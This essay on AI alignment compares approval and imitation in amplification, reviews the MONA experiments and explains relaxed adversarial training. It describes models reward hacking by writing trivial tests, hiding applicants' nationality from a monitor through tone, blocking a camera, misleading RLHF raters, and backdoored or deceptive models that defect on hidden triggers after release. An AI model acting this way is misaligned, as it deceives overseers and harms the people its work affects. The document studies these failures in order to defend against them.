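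Saunders also suggested making approval safer by limiting which answers the overseer may rate. An automated check could discard anything outside a safe class. For example, in a debate between two models, each move might have to be a direct quotation from a human text or come from a library of sentences people wrote in advance. A sceptical judge could quickly reject anything they didn't understand, and a model trained to imitate that judge could reject anything unlike its training examples. Saunders admitted that he hadn't worked this out in detail and that it might fail in some obvious way.

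These limits would have drawbacks. A library of existing sentences might have no way to express the new timetable. The forecast might be easy to understand but wrong, and a judge who rejects only confusing answers would then accept it. Still, Saunders's point weakens the contrast between the two methods, because the safety of each depends partly on how widely it lets a human or model search for answers that people will approve of.

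### Rating closeness to the human's own answer

Developers could try to recover HCH by changing what the human rates. The human would write an answer with M's help before seeing M's own answer, then rate how close the two are. An exact copy should get full marks, and if nothing else does, the best model satisfies M(Q) = Amp(M)(Q) and the limit is HCH again.

The weakness is that the human still has to read the model's answer. Suppose the human has written the standard case for the more expensive design. M responds with the forecast and says it agrees with the human on every important point and only corrects an arithmetic slip. The human might then think the forecast is what they had meant to say and give it full marks for closeness. The faithful copy would also get full marks, so the objective doesn't favour either answer. Hubinger is sceptical of the repair because his definition requires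 *every* optimal model to be aligned, so a tie with a manipulative answer is enough to remove the guarantee.

Having a program measure the distance would remove the rater whom the model could manipulate, but it can also teach the model to fail at the task. *Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's essays, gives an example. A human stacks some blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If the program measures how often the two do the same thing, slow stacking scores zero because the human never does it. Knocking the blocks over every time scores 5%, so the robot learns to do that. A person would see that stacking slowly is closer to what the human intended, so Christiano suggests having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the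 intended behaviour. But this brings back a rater whom the model can try to fool.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a way to keep the human from seeing the model's answer. Christiano's overseer Hugh and agent Arthur each attempt the task, and a second AI called Eva guesses which attempt is whose. Arthur scores a point if she guesses wrong and loses one if she guesses right. Hugh has to complete the task, but he tries to make his work look like Arthur's. In the block example, he would slow down to ten seconds, which Arthur can copy. Arthur gets no reward for results in the outside world, so he has less reason to plan anything harmful.

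This only teaches Arthur to do things that he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh could only walk and Arthur could only crawl, Arthur wouldn't learn to move at all. Eva also has to be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh has to understand her well enough to know what will fool her. The method protects against manipulation better than distance rating does, but it can't reward the new timetable if Hugh would never have thought of it.

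### Is judging easier than producing?

The case for approval depends on people being able to recognise good work they couldn't have done themselves. If they can, approval should make better use of each hour of human time and produce more capable models than imitation does. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Similarly, a team might need years to build a large website that a user can test in a few minutes.

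Hubinger is less sure that approval makes training more efficient. An example answer shows the model every word it should have used, while a rating is only a single number. A powerful language model could also measure the distance between two answers in a fairly sophisticated way, and that measure would be easier to optimise directly. Approval is more clearly better when the model finds something like the new timetable, which the human can appreciate but couldn't have supplied.

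The sudoku example is too easy, though, because anyone can check a complete grid against every rule. The properties that are easy to check often leave out some that matter, and an answer about transit can be wrong in ways that the human doesn't think to check. John Wentworth, who is sceptical of the general claim, gives the example of a desk. You can easily tell that it holds your computer, but it may put your neck at a slightly awkward angle that you don't notice until your neck hurts weeks later. Even then, you may not realise that the desk is the cause.

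The judge's task gets harder if someone is trying to fool them. A programmer can hide a flaw in one line of software, while a reviewer has to search every line. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike proposes using a second model to point out possible bugs, because checking whether a particular bug is real is much easier than finding it. In the transit example, the second model might point out that the forecast uses passenger numbers from the wrong city. The human can look this up and lower the rating from 9 to 2, and approval training will then select the timetable.

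This is the best reason to think that amplification makes approval safer, but it depends on the assistant finding the flaw. Critics reply that confirming one bug is very different from confirming that no bugs remain. Defenders say that an overseer can reject work that is too hard to check and ask for something clearer. That would be a good policy if every useful answer had a clear version, but Christiano has argued that some actions may work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects all of these gives up some of the performance that approval was supposed to provide.

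How quickly developers discover mistakes also matters. If the forecast fails within a month, they will see that the ratings were wrong and can change how they rate. But the results of a transit plan can take ten years to appear. Hubinger warns that approval training may look more competitive than it is for as long as its bad ideas go undetected, so developers comparing it with imitation could choose it because of bad answers they had mistaken for good ones.

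## Experiments on approval as a training signal

The results of some tasks, such as designing a transit plan, take years to appear. Researchers therefore test approval as a training signal on tasks where they know the right answers but the overseer doesn't. After training a model on the overseer's ratings, they can check whether it got better at the task or only at earning high ratings.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports three such tests, run at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a method close to one-step approval training. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea. The tests use approval without amplification, because the overseer is a fixed language model or a calculated value rather than a person with an assistant.

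### How MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward for something its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a single-step hack, one bad action earns the reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward only in combination, such as the loaded survey and the tram plan that later relied on it.

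Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for what follows it. At every step, it favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected total of later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. Developers split each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run the usual learning algorithm on these steps. The agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands how each step helps.

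Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates a set of easy tests 0.8, and the program passes all of them. The overseer rates a thorough set 0.9, but the program passes only 60% of it. If both scores count equally, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the easy tests, with a total reward of 1.8 against 1.5. MONA updates the test-writing step using only the overseer's rating, so it favors the thorough tests. The overseer doesn't have to work out why the agent would write easy tests, as long as they look slightly worse.

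Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way gains nothing from controlling later states or rewards. It can still gain from influencing the approval itself, for example by making a rater expect good results from a bad action. The proof covers only incentives, so a model might still set up a later hack for reasons its training never rewarded.

They also prove that if the approval is exactly the result an expert would expect to get by taking over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as a perfect imitator. This is an advantage of approval over imitation, but performance here is the reward as the developers measure it. If they measure the wrong thing, the improvement may not be one they want.

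### Easy tests and hidden nationalities

The first experiment used the coding task. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A separate, fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The solution's score was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The rating of the tests counted only a tenth as much as this score, so the model had a strong incentive to write easy tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

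After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was cheating. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Every test was correct and the program passed them all. Later in training it switched to programs that always returned the same value. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests kept out of training.

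Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why MONA should prevent this, because an overseer who checks only correctness should give full marks to ten copies of one correct test. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, agreed that with such an overseer, MONA wouldn't push the model away from easy tests. The model would avoid them only because it already tended not to write them. He thought the language model doing the rating probably also gave fuller tests higher ratings, although nobody had asked it to. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone.

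Lindner defends the rater as a fair stand-in for a person who can't fully judge the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. That seems reasonable, but it means the result depends on the overseer having a slight preference for good work. The experiment supports the claim that an overseer can prevent a multi-step hack without understanding it, but doesn't show that an overseer without that preference would be enough.

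In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one after seeing only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, so a monitor penalised any summary that hinted at it.

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that ordinary reinforcement learning reached a near-perfect score, which no model could do without using nationality. The model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor hardly ever detected this. One Welsh applicant, labelled "accept" in the data, had an income only $355 above her expenses, yet the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English,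 the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model got about 70% of decisions right, and changing the nationality didn't affect its score. Its accuracy on the measured reward was therefore about 30 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, as the researchers intended.

This experiment is better evidence about myopia than about approval. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, and ordinary reinforcement learning still produced a model that hid the information. The monitor's judgment therefore had little effect. MONA avoided the hack because it gave the summary no credit for the loan decision that followed.

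### The blocked camera and a learned overseer

The third experiment used a simple four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, so the agent should only score once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. To set the approval signal, the researchers calculated how well an ideal agent, which delivers one box and stops, would do from each position.

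In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data the DeepMind team had released, then tried replacing the calculated approval with learned approval.

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

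The first two rows confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original team's runs, not a new full-length training run. For the third row, Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. Heath then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to a realistic overseer, who has to learn what good behaviour looks like, but the result is hard to interpret. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents, and most of Heath's settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might have produced a competent and honest agent, or it might have brought the hack back. Heath's overseer also learned to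 recognise the hack directly, although the main advantage of MONA is that the overseer doesn't need to.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the approval and the number of steps the agent could plan ahead. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent did the intended task less consistently, but even with large errors they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very inaccurate approval.

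A longer horizon generally made the agent both more capable and more likely to hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the horizon could be longer before the agent found the hack. Ideally, a developer would set the horizon just short of that point, but they wouldn't normally know how many steps the hack takes.

To test whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never happen to try it, the researchers started an agent from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed this habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the task. This is good evidence that the training signal matters as well as the agent's starting policy, at least when the overseer's ratings favour the right behaviour as clearly as they did here.

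The team also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in the size of their bids, but went back to competing, just as they did under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Commenters on the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers replied that they had tried more realistic settings, but at the time they found it very hard to train language models over several steps by any method. They had since moved on to other work.

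### Should the overseer look at results?

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by checking what each summary led to. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, had it decide the loan, and approved the summary if the decision was correct. The model under training soon learned to write a favourable or unfavourable summary according to nationality, and the fixed copy followed the hint. The hack returned even though the training was still myopic, because approval now depended on the outcome, which myopia was supposed to keep out of the training signal.

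This creates a difficulty for amplification. An overseer rating a transit plan would like M to simulate the plan or forecast its effects, but approval based on a forecast can reward a hack much as approval based on the actual results would. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer approves only actions that would help them finish the task themselves. A less strict overseer may also approve an action if they can see why it would help a more capable agent. They can also delegate the prediction to a more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might then notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. At the far end, the overseer watches the whole plan play out and bases the approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

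On AXRP, Filan brought up an example from Richard Ngo in which an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The reader imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Approval given one paragraph at a time can therefore still reward a bad long-term plan. Lindner accepted this, but thought a model was unlikely to learn such a plan in training unless it was already trying to deceive people.

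In Filan's more useful account, approval fails when the overseer foresees the book's success but not the propaganda behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the success has no reason to reward the plan for it, and one who foresees both will reject the plan. Lindner thought an overseer would rarely foresee the success without the propaganda, since that requires predicting the result well while misunderstanding how it comes about. But an assistant that is better at forecasting than at explaining could put an amplified overseer in this position.

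A strict overseer avoids the problem by rejecting plans they can't follow, including good ones. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Filan, who follows computer Go, disagreed about this move because the commentators found it strange but didn't dismiss it. He thinks experts can understand many such moves after looking ten moves ahead.

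He suggested training a Go program on the approval of another program that plays like a good amateur, then measuring how far the first could surpass the second. This would test how much capability is lost by training on approval better than any of the three tasks, since Go has an exact score and a wide range of skill. Filan thought a graduate student could plausibly do it, and Lindner agreed that such systems are no longer very hard to train.

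Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of 2025 systems to monitor for reward hacking instead of using MONA. They considered current hacks detectable and didn't think preventing them was worth giving up performance. They also warned that training against a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning could teach a model to evade the monitor, as happened in the loan task.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

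MONA does nothing to stop a model from deceiving its rater in a single step. In the coding task, models sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. Lindner thinks such hacks are easier to catch than multi-step ones, because a single step gives the model fewer ways to trick the overseer. But approval training on questions like the transit one involves only single steps, so single-step hacks are its main problem.

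Developers commonly train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people judge individual responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions or write programs, and had people evaluate the results. They concluded that the imperfect training reward had led the models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

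To see whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the models had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure.

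Unaided raters can therefore approve a polished but incorrect passenger forecast, and they might mark down a correct one with a clumsy explanation. An overseer in the first round of approval-based amplification has the same problem. The comparison with the perfect reward shows that the fault lay in the approval reward and not simply in training the model harder, but a perfect reward can't replace approval in practice because nobody has a list of correct transit plans.

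Heath also cites work by Gao and colleagues on reward models, which learn to predict human ratings. As training raised a model's score on the reward model, its score on a more reliable measure rose at first and then fell. We would expect this from the optimiser's curse. Some optimisation for approval can be useful even if a lot is harmful, but a developer who sees only the approval score won't know when to stop.

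Showing raters the consequences of an answer might help with flattery. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to let raters see a simulated outcome before they judge an answer, since bad advice looks less attractive once its consequences are visible. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes approval depend on outcomes again, with the same danger as in the loan task. They would rather have raters judge by foresight and use other methods, such as better-assisted oversight, against single-step deception. So the protection against multi-step hacks seems to depend on finding a good way to help a person judge an answer they can't evaluate alone, which is the problem amplification addresses.

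### Help for the overseer

The coding task is a simple case of assisted oversight, because the model's tests help the overseer judge its program, much as M's answers help the human in Amp(M). Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the tests became misleading because the model got more reward when they caught fewer errors. They remained useful under MONA. This supports training the assistant in amplification by giving M approval for how helpful its replies look, with no credit for the rating they lead to. The experiment doesn't show how much the tests improved the overseer's judgement, because it didn't compare overseers with and without them.

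A commenter on the blog post suggested another missing comparison, with an overseer that chooses the actions itself. The MONA agent might merely learn to pick what the overseer would have picked, or learn actions that impress the overseer but achieve nothing. The approach is only worth using if the agent finds good actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. One of the researchers replied that the true scores rose during training in both language-model tasks, which suggests that the agent was improving on a model like the one that rated it. This is encouraging, but the agent in the coding task started with instructions to program badly, while its rater did not. The feedback also included whether programs ran and whether loan decisions were correct, so the improvement didn't come from approval alone.

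Other comments described proposals much closer to approval-based amplification. One commenter worried that an agent working on a computer would learn to fool its judges, and suggested using copies of the agent with more time to think as the judges. The judges would then improve whenever the agent did. Another commenter proposed a version that keeps a person involved. The person sees a problem, part of the agent's reasoning and two possible next steps, while two models argue about which step is better. The person is told to prefer a series of understandable steps to a leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and its scores become the approval. The commenter thought this would work for agents below superhuman level, provided the models didn't collude and the person didn't become too confused to judge.

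These were suggestions, and the MONA experiments didn't test them. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath ran the full loop of approval-based amplification, in which the newly trained model becomes the next overseer's assistant. Their overseers stayed the same throughout training, so the experiments can't show whether the assistant's help improves from round to round, or whether a small error in one round grows in later ones.

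Much of the case for amplification depends on those later rounds. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a reader argued that developers could start with a human who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next AI. The author accepted this as a valid counterargument to part of the essay but rejected the overall picture for other reasons.

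Another commenter on the MONA post proposed that a weaker, trusted model should make the decisions while a stronger one learns to give advice that the weaker model approves of. One of the researchers replied that if the weaker model is also trained on how well the task turns out, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model recommends and stop being a check on it. Without that training, the weaker model remains a check, but the stronger model may eventually become too capable for it to judge.

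## How relaxed adversarial training penalises possible catastrophes

An overseer who rates M's answers sees only the answers M gives in training. Suppose a city uses M to write software for its train signals. M writes sound code throughout training and the overseer approves of it, but M would add a back door if it detected that nobody was going to audit an update. In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer estimates how likely M is to do something like this after release, and M's score falls as the estimate rises.

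The penalty covers only *unacceptable* behaviour, which roughly means catastrophic behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) takes this idea from Christiano. He wants a standard such that people would be happy with any model that always meets it and earns a high average reward, and such that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder. Writing a clumsy program, making an honest mistake or writing no program at all is acceptable, but inserting the back door is unacceptable.

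The overseer could give unacceptable answers low ratings. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but doubts that it's enough. Low ratings only make M acceptable on average over the training inputs, so they don't guarantee that it will be acceptable on different inputs after release. M may also have learned an objective of its own that happened to earn good ratings.

### Situations that nobody can produce

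In ordinary adversarial training, a second model called the adversary looks for inputs that make M misbehave, and developers penalise M for each one the adversary finds. For the signalling software, the adversary might write a fake memo announcing that the city has dismissed its auditors. If M responds by adding a back door, the next update makes that response less likely. Once the adversary can't find any more inputs that make M misbehave, the developers can hope that none remain.

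Christiano's example of how this fails uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. Suppose M behaves well unless its input contains those primes, and then does something catastrophic. M can recognise the primes with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to find them to produce the input, which it couldn't do even if it knew exactly how M worked. Someone may factor the number one day, though, and M might then receive the primes in its input and do something catastrophic.

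The example is contrived, but the same thing can happen with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. Hubinger suggests a model that waits for the year 2030, and *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes one that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An adversary can type a false date, but M might look for other signs of the year that are harder to fake. M could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The adversary can at least prove that RSA-2048 has factors, but nobody knows whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, so an adversary that had to show that a dangerous input was possible would fail.

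Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task, which gives the method its name. The adversary only has to provide a *pseudo-input*, which is a description of the dangerous situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Since there is no actual input to try, the overseer studies M to work out what it would do with an input that fits the description.

Christiano wants pseudo-inputs to meet two requirements. It should be easy enough for M to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find one on which M would behave unacceptably, if any exist. Very broad descriptions help with the second requirement but make the first impossible. For example, the adversary could always propose "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone". M fails on these by definition, so a very safe model would get the same penalty as a dangerous one. Christiano would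 therefore let a description specify what an input contains, but not that M fails on it.

### From a yes-or-no penalty to a probability

In Hubinger's notation, x is an input that M might receive, and a pseudo-input α is a test that each input either passes or fails. α(x) means that x passes, so if α is "contains the factors of RSA-2048", α(x) is true when x contains them. The adversary is the amplified overseer answering a question about M:

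Adv(M) = Amp(M)( "On which pseudo-input is M most likely to act unacceptably?" )

The reply is a piece of text, which we read as the description α. A checker C then asks the same overseer about it:

C(M, α) = Amp(M)( "Is M unacceptable on α?" )

C equals 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The penalty is the checker's verdict on the adversary's choice:

penalty(M) = C(M, Adv(M))

This version depends heavily on the restriction on pseudo-inputs. It also gives M the same penalty of 1 for a failure that could happen every day and for one that will almost certainly never happen. Hubinger therefore replaces the verdict with two probabilities. Let

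P_M(A | B) = Amp(M)( "How likely is A, given B?" )

and let x ∼ deploy mean that x is an input M receives after release. C(M, x) now means that M acts unacceptably on the particular input x. With α = Adv(M), the new penalty is

penalty(M) = P_M( α(x) | x ∼ deploy ) × P_M( C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy )

The first factor is the overseer's estimate of how likely the described situation is to arise. The second is their estimate of how likely M is to act unacceptably if it does. Here are some made-up figures for the signalling model:

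| Situation the adversary describes | Chance that an input fits | Chance that M then acts unacceptably | Penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An update nobody will audit | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| The factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a million | 100% | 1 in a million |
| Inputs that make M want to kill everyone | 1 in a trillion | 100% | 1 in a trillion |

The adversary should choose the unaudited update. The last description's low probability now makes its penalty tiny, so the developers don't need a rule against it.

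The RSA-2048 figures show a weakness of considering one input at a time. If M receives a million independent inputs, a one-in-a-million trigger has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and even one catastrophe may be unacceptable. Hubinger also gives a version for a fixed set of deployment inputs, in which the first factor is the chance that at least one of them fits the description. This version seems better for irreversible catastrophes.

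Multiplying the two factors gives the chance that an input fits α and M acts unacceptably on it. If the estimates are right, this is at most M's total risk, and it is less if M can also fail on inputs that α leaves out. Hubinger originally wrote that the two are equal only if α picks out exactly the inputs on which M fails. A commenter pointed out that α only has to include all of those inputs. An α that covers every input would therefore work, but it wouldn't help the overseer find the failures.

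The adversary could also answer "an input on which M acts unacceptably". The second factor is then 1, the first is M's total risk, and the overseer has to estimate that risk without help. Hubinger keeps the adversary anyway because developers can require descriptions in a form the overseer can easily check, and can train the adversary directly by rewarding it for descriptions that raise the second factor.

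The meaning of these probabilities is also unclear. If M always gives the same answer to the same input, what it would do with the factors is already settled, and the overseer is uncertain only because they can't work it out. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer for a price instead. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the situation arises and M acts unacceptably, and refunds the buyer in full if the situation never arises. An overseer who would expect to break even at a price of 30 cents is in effect assigning a 30% probability to M acting unacceptably if the situation arises.

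Later work has kept the idea of penalising an estimated probability. Wu (2024) explains in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that minimising such an estimate generalises adversarial training. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents ways to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe without running the model on concrete inputs.

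### Adding the penalty to approval

Relaxed adversarial training adds a second aim to approval-based amplification. For a new model M′, the full objective is to maximise

average approval of M′'s answers − λ × penalty(M′)

where λ is a weight that the developers choose. In the imitative version, M′ minimises its distance from Amp(M)'s answers plus the same penalty.

For example, suppose one version of M′ has an average rating of 0.80 and an estimated risk of 2%, while another has a rating of 0.75 and a risk of 0.1%. If λ is 1, the riskier version scores higher (about 0.78 against 0.75), but if λ is 10, it scores lower (0.60 against 0.74). If λ is very large, a model that never does anything might score higher than both, because useless answers count as acceptable.

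Hubinger notes that developers can combine the two signals into one rating, because the same overseer judges both the answers and the risk, and oversight is a form of approval. For the signalling software, the overseer would read the new code, consider what M′ might do with an unaudited update, and give a single number.

One rating can express both approval and the penalty, but approval is about one answer, while the penalty is about M′ as a whole. The REINFORCE update compares each rating with the average, so if the overseer takes 0.2 off every rating because M′ seems dangerous, the average also falls by 0.2 and the update doesn't change. Ratings of single answers are therefore not enough to train on, and the penalty only has an effect if the developers can tell which changes to M′ would reduce it. They could compare slightly different versions of M′, or train a predictor of the penalty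 that reads M′'s internal computation and shows which parameters to adjust.

Approval training could also make the risk harder to estimate. It rewards M for convincing the human, and Hubinger worries that this might make M more likely to hide things during an inspection. But it also rewards M for giving the human useful information, which could make Amp(M) a better inspector than imitation would. We don't know which effect would be larger.

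A model that earns the highest approval and convinces the overseer that it is safe would still be optimal after the penalty, so the doubts about the approval tree remain. In particular, a polished but incorrect passenger forecast leads to a bad transit plan rather than a catastrophe, so it may count as acceptable. Developers could count deception itself as unacceptable, but the overseer would then have to recognise it in ordinary answers as well as in rare situations.

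### What good behaviour in training can prove

The simplest kind of dangerous model has a small random chance of failing at every step. Suppose this chance is constant and the steps are independent. Let p be the unknown probability that M behaves acceptably at a given step, and assume that before training we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible.

After n acceptable steps in a row, high values of p are much more plausible than low ones, with a probability density of (n + 1)pⁿ. If we average pᵐ over these values, the chance that M also behaves acceptably at all of the next m steps is (n + 1)/(m + n + 1). The chance of at least one failure in m deployment steps is therefore

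m / (m + n + 1)

With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment steps, the chance of at least one catastrophe during deployment is about 1%. With a million of each it is about 50%, and with 100 million deployment steps it is about 99%. Testing is therefore reassuring only if M does much less after release than it did in training, but developers usually want it to do much more. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative, since we might have good reason to expect random catastrophes to be very rare.

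The chance of catastrophe is much lower if people can recover from a single failure. Suppose the city can remove one back door but not two, and the chance of at least one is 1%. Hubinger's simulations suggest that the chance of two or more is roughly 1% squared, or 0.01%. If only two failures *in a row* would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe over 10,000 steps is below one in ten million. Continuing to train M after release can help if it lets people correct the first failure before a second makes the damage permanent, but it doesn't remove the problem, because some of M's actions will still be impossible to undo.

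All of this assumes that training steps and deployment steps come from the same distribution. A deceptive model breaks this assumption by searching for any difference between the two and changing its behaviour when it finds one. For example, a million good answers to inputs without the factors of RSA-2048 are very weak evidence of what M will do with an input that contains them.

A deceptive model that couldn't tell training from deployment might misbehave at random. Suppose it aims to act on its own goal at least once after release, and developers will correct it if it does so in training. Its best strategy is then to misbehave with a small fixed probability at each step. With n training steps and m deployment steps, a model that gets through training has an m/(m + n) chance of misbehaving after release, which is almost the same as before. With a million training steps and 10,000 deployment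 steps, it would have about a 63% chance of being caught in training and, if it wasn't, about a 1% chance of misbehaving after release. Even this could be too optimistic, because the model might save its misbehaviour for the inputs where it would most advance its goal, and those may be the ones where people have most to lose.

Hubinger considers making the training and deployment distributions match. Developers could use M only on inputs that M itself classifies as typical of training, or train it to forget the differences it has learned between the two distributions. If this worked, the m/(m + n + 1) calculation would apply again, but developers would still need far more training steps than deployment steps.

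### Harder kinds of failure

Pseudo-inputs are mainly a response to *conditional defection*, in which M misbehaves only when it sees a particular trigger. Some triggers, such as the factors of RSA-2048, are hard to plan for because the overseer can't sample inputs that contain them. But the overseer only needs to consider triggers that M can recognise, because other features of the input shouldn't affect whether M misbehaves. Amp(M) has M's help, so it should be able to consider all of these triggers. This is a decent reason for optimism, provided that M helps honestly.

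A different problem arises if M learns while it is in use. Suppose M handles an unfamiliar railway by running its own learning process, which produces a new procedure for controlling the signals. This procedure may be dangerous even if M's objective is fine, so a guarantee about M must also cover whatever M creates. A deceptive M could also bias the learning process towards procedures that share its goals.

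M may behave well only because it hasn't noticed that it could control the signals, or hasn't had long enough to work out how. Hubinger calls this *suboptimality alignment*. M has no hidden plan for the overseer to find, but it would form one given more time or information, so the overseer has to consider what M might become as well as what it is now. Other AI systems or people might even look for the piece of information that would make M dangerous.

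One commenter worried that this makes the adversary's job much harder than M's, because the adversary has to think up the dangerous situation in advance, while M only has to react when it gets there. A model that is already deceptive has usually thought of the situation itself, so an adversary who can read M's reasoning could find the trigger there. This doesn't work if M is safe only because it hasn't thought of such situations. The commenter's distinction seems broadly right to me, and it suggests that the method is better suited to detecting plans M already has than to predicting how its intentions might change.

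The last hard case is a model with its own internal standard for what the overseer will accept. This could be harmless, or even useful, if M's standard matches the overseer's and M uses it to stay within bounds. But M could also use it to predict when the overseer will miss misbehaviour, and misbehave only then. The overseer would have to look for differences between M's standard and its own. A record of how M's standard developed over training might show whether M had shaped it to deceive.

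### What has to go right

The overseer that inspects M includes M itself. If M is already unacceptable, the help it gives during the inspection may be unacceptable too, which Hubinger calls the recursion problem. Having a real human in Amp(M), at least early on, should make the overseer more trustworthy than M alone. The method also only has to work on the models that training passes through, so failing on a thoroughly deceptive model wouldn't matter if training never produces one.

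The developers can build the overseer from an older version of M that they already trust. Suppose that version can reliably inspect its successors for the next 1,000 training steps. Before those steps run out, the overseer checks the latest model. If it finds a problem, it checks the model from halfway through the steps, then keeps halving the interval that contains the change. After about ten checks, it finds the step where the problem began, and the developers retrain from just before that step. This works even if M becomes unacceptable within the 1,000 steps, as long as M doesn't also become able to fool the overseer.

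Even with a trustworthy overseer, the inspection itself has to work. Let ε be the largest risk the developers will tolerate, such as 0.1%. Hubinger gives four conditions:

1. If the overseer puts M's risk below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's risk is above ε, some pseudo-input exists that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
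4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a model whose risk the overseer confidently puts below ε.

To make accurate estimates, the overseer needs to know what counts as unacceptable and what M will encounter after release, both of which are difficult. One commenter doubted that people could judge in advance what would be acceptable in a future they barely understand, and suggested that acceptable behaviour should include responding properly to feedback as it arrives. The overseer also gets some of its knowledge of the deployment inputs from M, which is risky because the better M understands how deployment differs from training, the better it can choose when to misbehave.

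Finding evidence against a bad model is easier, because the overseer can be suspicious by default. Suppose they assign a 5% risk to any model they don't understand. The adversary then only has to describe a plausible failure that nobody can rule out, such as M adding a back door to an unaudited update, without proving that it will happen. If the model is opaque, there are many such failures to describe.

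A perfectly safe opaque model also gets a 5% risk estimate, so the penalty can't distinguish it from an opaque model that would act catastrophically if it saw the factors of RSA-2048. To get an estimate below 0.1%, a model has to be safe and the overseer has to be able to establish that. A safe model would presumably cooperate, but it may be unable to explain its own computation, just as an honest person can't always explain how they recognise a face.

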